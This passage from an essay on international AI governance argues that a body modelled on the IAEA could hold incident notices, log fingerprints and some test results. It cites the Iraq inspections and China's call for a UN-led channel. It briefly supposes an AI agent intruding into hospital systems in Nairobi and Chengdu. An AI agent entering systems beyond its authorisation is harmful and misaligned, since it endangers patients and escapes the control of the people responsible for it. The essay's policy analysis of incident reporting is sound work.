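The IAEA already handles sensitive nuclear information. Its inspectors enter nuclear plants and keep confidential records of what is inside them. For its 2011 report on Iran's suspected weapons work, the agency used information from more than ten governments, some of it from intelligence services. People sometimes argue that an international body could never handle sensitive information about AI because it would leak or states would refuse to supply it, but the nuclear cases show that this is too sweeping. States could build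 a secure channel for the Network too, if they wanted one.

They would have good reason to limit what went into it. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Newspapers revealed this in 1999, and the inspectors lost much of their credibility. Inspectors work best with a precise list of what they may see. On those terms, an AI body could plausibly hold incident notices, log fingerprints and some test results, but it would not get an informer's name and probably not the NSA's benchmark.

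China might prefer such a body to a bilateral channel. Its foreign ministry said on 28 September that it would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing would gain influence from this, but its position is also reasonable. If an American AI agent entered a hospital's systems in Nairobi, the US–China channel would not help Kenya, whereas the 1986 convention covers any member that fallout may reach.

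Even if the notice about the Chengdu hospital were perfect, Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe it and whether to treat the intrusion as a crime. Someone would then have to tell the hospital which machines it could disconnect while patients depended on them.
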